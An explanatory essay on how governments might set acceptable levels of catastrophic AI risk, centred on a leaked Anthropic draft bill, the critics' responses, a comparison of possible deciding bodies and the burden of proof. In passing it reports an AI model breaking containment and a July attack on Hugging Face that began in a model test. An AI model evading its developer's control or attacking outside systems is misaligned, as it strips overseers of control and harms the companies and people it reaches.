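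A few scientists have proposed numerical limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be below about 1 in 100 million a year. A partial precedent dates from 1945, when the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided that work on the atomic bomb should stop if the chance of the explosion destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to make a similar calculation.

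Russell's limit comes to about 1 in a million over a century, which is 50,000 times lower than the researchers' median forecast. It sounds extremely strict, but whether it is depends on the comparison. With eight billion people alive, it allows an average of 80 deaths a year:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80

An accident that would kill 50 people and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. To match that average, the limit for human extinction would have to be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and many people would want it even lower because extinction also prevents future generations from existing. Nobody could show that any technology met such a limit. A single number for "AI risk" is therefore unlikely to work, and a government would need different limits for harms of different sizes.

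Surveys could be more useful if researchers put these choices to people directly. For instance, they could describe the benefits and ask whether a 1 in 5,000 chance of 50 deaths would be acceptable, then repeat the question with other numbers. Earlier research on risk perception suggests that the answers would probably change with the wording and with how much people knew, so they could inform a decision but not settle it.

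### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Americans had a public argument about a specific limit. Politico had obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their models. The companies may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.
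2. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" tells the department within 72 hours.
3. If the department agrees, it asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. No other federal agency may halt the model's development, release or internal use.

The government could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

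The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters a developer has to plan for. The draft uses them to determine when the government may step in, so this power would not cover any harm below them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable $900 million loss would not qualify. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), AI-powered fraud would not qualify either.

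The draft also replaces SB 53's "material" risk with an "imminent" one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths in the next five years. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, far above the threshold, but it is doubtful whether a judge would call the danger imminent. The draft sets a threshold for severity and requires the risk to be imminent, but leaves the judge to decide how probable the harm must be.

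The reaction was hostile, including from people who usually support Anthropic's views on safety. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the Commerce Department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would owe the department's view no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. Calvin thought the draft made this worse by removing some of the states' own powers to stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly wrote that preventing a release would arguably become legally harder than it is today.

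Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). He criticised Anthropic for omitting a requirement that the government license evaluators, who would otherwise compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

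Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the fullest defence, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law and would not protect companies from lawsuits. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, as they do when the government acts against urgent workplace dangers. But he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

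Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also noted that July's attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold. This objection is weaker as a criticism of the reporting rules, because the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. It is strong if one thinks a model that breaks into a real company should be stopped before it does a billion dollars of damage.

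The worry about abuse has some basis too. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the administration had repeatedly singled out Anthropic for arbitrary sanctions after the company refused to let the government use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. After that experience, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, but it also has a commercial interest in making its products hard to stop. Either motive could lead to the same draft, so outsiders can't tell from the text which mattered more.

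Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes within days. On 30 November Amodei published five proposed rules, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises. They would let states pass stricter laws, and would allow someone to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. This shifts from counting deaths to capability thresholds, but somebody would still have to set the limits and decide how much progress in safeguards was enough.

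None of this was law by early December. Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. President Trump still opposed anything that might hinder the industry.

### Who could decide?

The dispute over the draft was partly about who should make the final decision. Anthropic preferred a judge, the FRONTIER Act called for a cabinet member, and the states wanted to keep their own powers.

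A legislature has the best claim to choose an acceptable level of risk, because the people who would bear the risk can vote its members out. Its members do not need to understand neural networks to do this, just as British MPs did not need to know how to culture an embryo to set a limit on embryo research. A legislature's main weakness is that it is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed committee in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

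A minister can act in days. The export controls of June 2026 were the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, according to the research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But there was no published standard for using the power to impose them. Members of both parties asked what the legal basis was, one affected company sued, and developers could not learn from the episode how much risk the government would accept next time. British ministers will have more guidance when they authorise self-driving cars, because Parliament has given them a standard in words.

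A specialised regulator can hire people who understand the models and can revise a limit without waiting for a new law, but its mandate must be wide enough to cover the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

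A standards body has the technical knowledge to turn an acceptable level of risk into tests, but Orwat and colleagues' doubts about its legitimacy apply here too. It would be better suited to working out how to measure a risk of 1 in 5,000 than to deciding that such a risk is acceptable.

A citizens' assembly is made up of ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear from experts over several days and can consider trade-offs more carefully than survey respondents. Belgium convened an assembly of 60 citizens to discuss AI in 2024, but asked them for broad recommendations, not a level of risk. An assembly could probably say whether people would accept more risk in exchange for medical research. But it would have no authority of its own, and its recommendations would matter only if a government had promised to respond to them.

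Insurers could set a level indirectly by charging risky companies more, but this works only for losses the insurers would have to pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million, so the premium would reflect about 1 percent of the risk. Several American insurers have asked for permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies, which suggests they don't yet know how to price it.

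Courts usually act only after an injury, but they can order a company to stop before one occurs. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. A judge who granted it would have to decide what "adequate" means for the whole company on the evidence in one lawsuit. Judges are independent and have to give reasons, but they have no staff to evaluate models and can't hold a public consultation.

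Finally, governments could agree on a level. This is the only arrangement that would stop companies from moving to the most lenient country, and it would protect people who live far from any AI company. But it would be slow. As far as is publicly known, the 27 countries that promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds have not yet agreed on a number.

| Who decides | Legitimacy | Competence | Speed | Any trial on AI |
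|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | High | Good on values, weak on testing | Slow | Bans on some uses in the EU; severity figures in California |
| Minister | Moderate, through the government | Depends on advisers | Very fast | American export controls, June 2026 |
| Regulator | Depends on its mandate | High if well staffed | Fairly fast | The European Commission's powers since August 2026 |
| Standards body | Low for value judgments | High on measurement | Slow | European standards in preparation |
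| Citizens' assembly | High if representative, but not binding | Good on trade-offs after briefing | Months | Belgium, 2024, without a risk level |
| Insurers | Low | Good where they have records of losses | Fast once they have data | Mostly attempts to exclude AI |
| Courts | Moderate | Good on evidence, weak on policy | Slow, except for emergency orders | The states' lawsuit against OpenAI |
| International agreement | Moderate, through governments | Can pool expertise | Very slow | The Seoul promise of 2024 |

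These bodies could share the work. A legislature could choose the acceptable level of risk after hearing from a citizens' assembly, a regulator could turn that level into capability thresholds, and companies could challenge the regulator in court. This is close to how Britain regulates embryo research and plans to regulate self-driving cars. If the legislature doesn't choose the level, the regulator or the judge will have to.

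### Limits that expire

Legislators may be more willing to adopt a limit if they know it is temporary. They might set 1 in 5,000 for two years, collect the companies' estimates, and then decide again. A limit that proved far too strict or too lax would last only those two years.

Anthropic (2026) suggested something similar for individual models in the Advanced AI Framework, on which it based the draft bill. In an emergency, an agency could impose a provisional restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would answer much of Mowshowitz's objection, because the government could stop the model before a court ruled, and much of the company's worry, because a baseless order would not last. Amodei's five rules include another temporary measure, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve later ones. Imposing a wait doesn't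 require agreement on an acceptable level of risk, but someone would still have to decide what to do if the danger remained when the wait ended.

In its comments on a Californian report, LawAI recommends that legislators schedule periodic reviews and name a body with the information and expertise to update the thresholds.

An expiry date can also favour whoever benefits from legislative inaction. In June 2026 an American surveillance law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapsed after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it. If an AI limit expired the same way, deadlock would favour developers, or their opponents if expiry made development illegal. A milder default would keep the old limit in force until legislators adopted a new one, though they would then have less reason to hurry.

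### Who has to prove it?

When estimates differ a thousandfold, the burden of proof may determine the outcome of more cases than the limit does. In the earlier example, the estimates were 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, and neither side could prove whether the true risk was above or below 1 in 5,000. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade the judge, so the model would stay on sale. If the company had to persuade a regulator first, as the operator of an offshore oil platform does in Britain, the model would stay off the market.

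There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They have the models, the test results and the staff, and they make the profit. Having to prove their case also gives them a reason to look for evidence, which they would otherwise have reason to avoid if they benefited from not knowing.

But a very strict burden of proof would amount to a ban. To show from experience alone that a risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year, with 95 percent confidence, a company would need about 15,000 years of operation without an accident. Nuclear engineers instead estimate risk using failure records for individual parts, but AI companies have few such records. People who want development to stop may favour the strict burden for this reason, but they should then argue openly for a ban.

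A law could require less than proof. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators from both parties were discussing requiring AI developers to show, if the commerce secretary asked, that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products. A developer could meet such a requirement without thousands of years of data. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".
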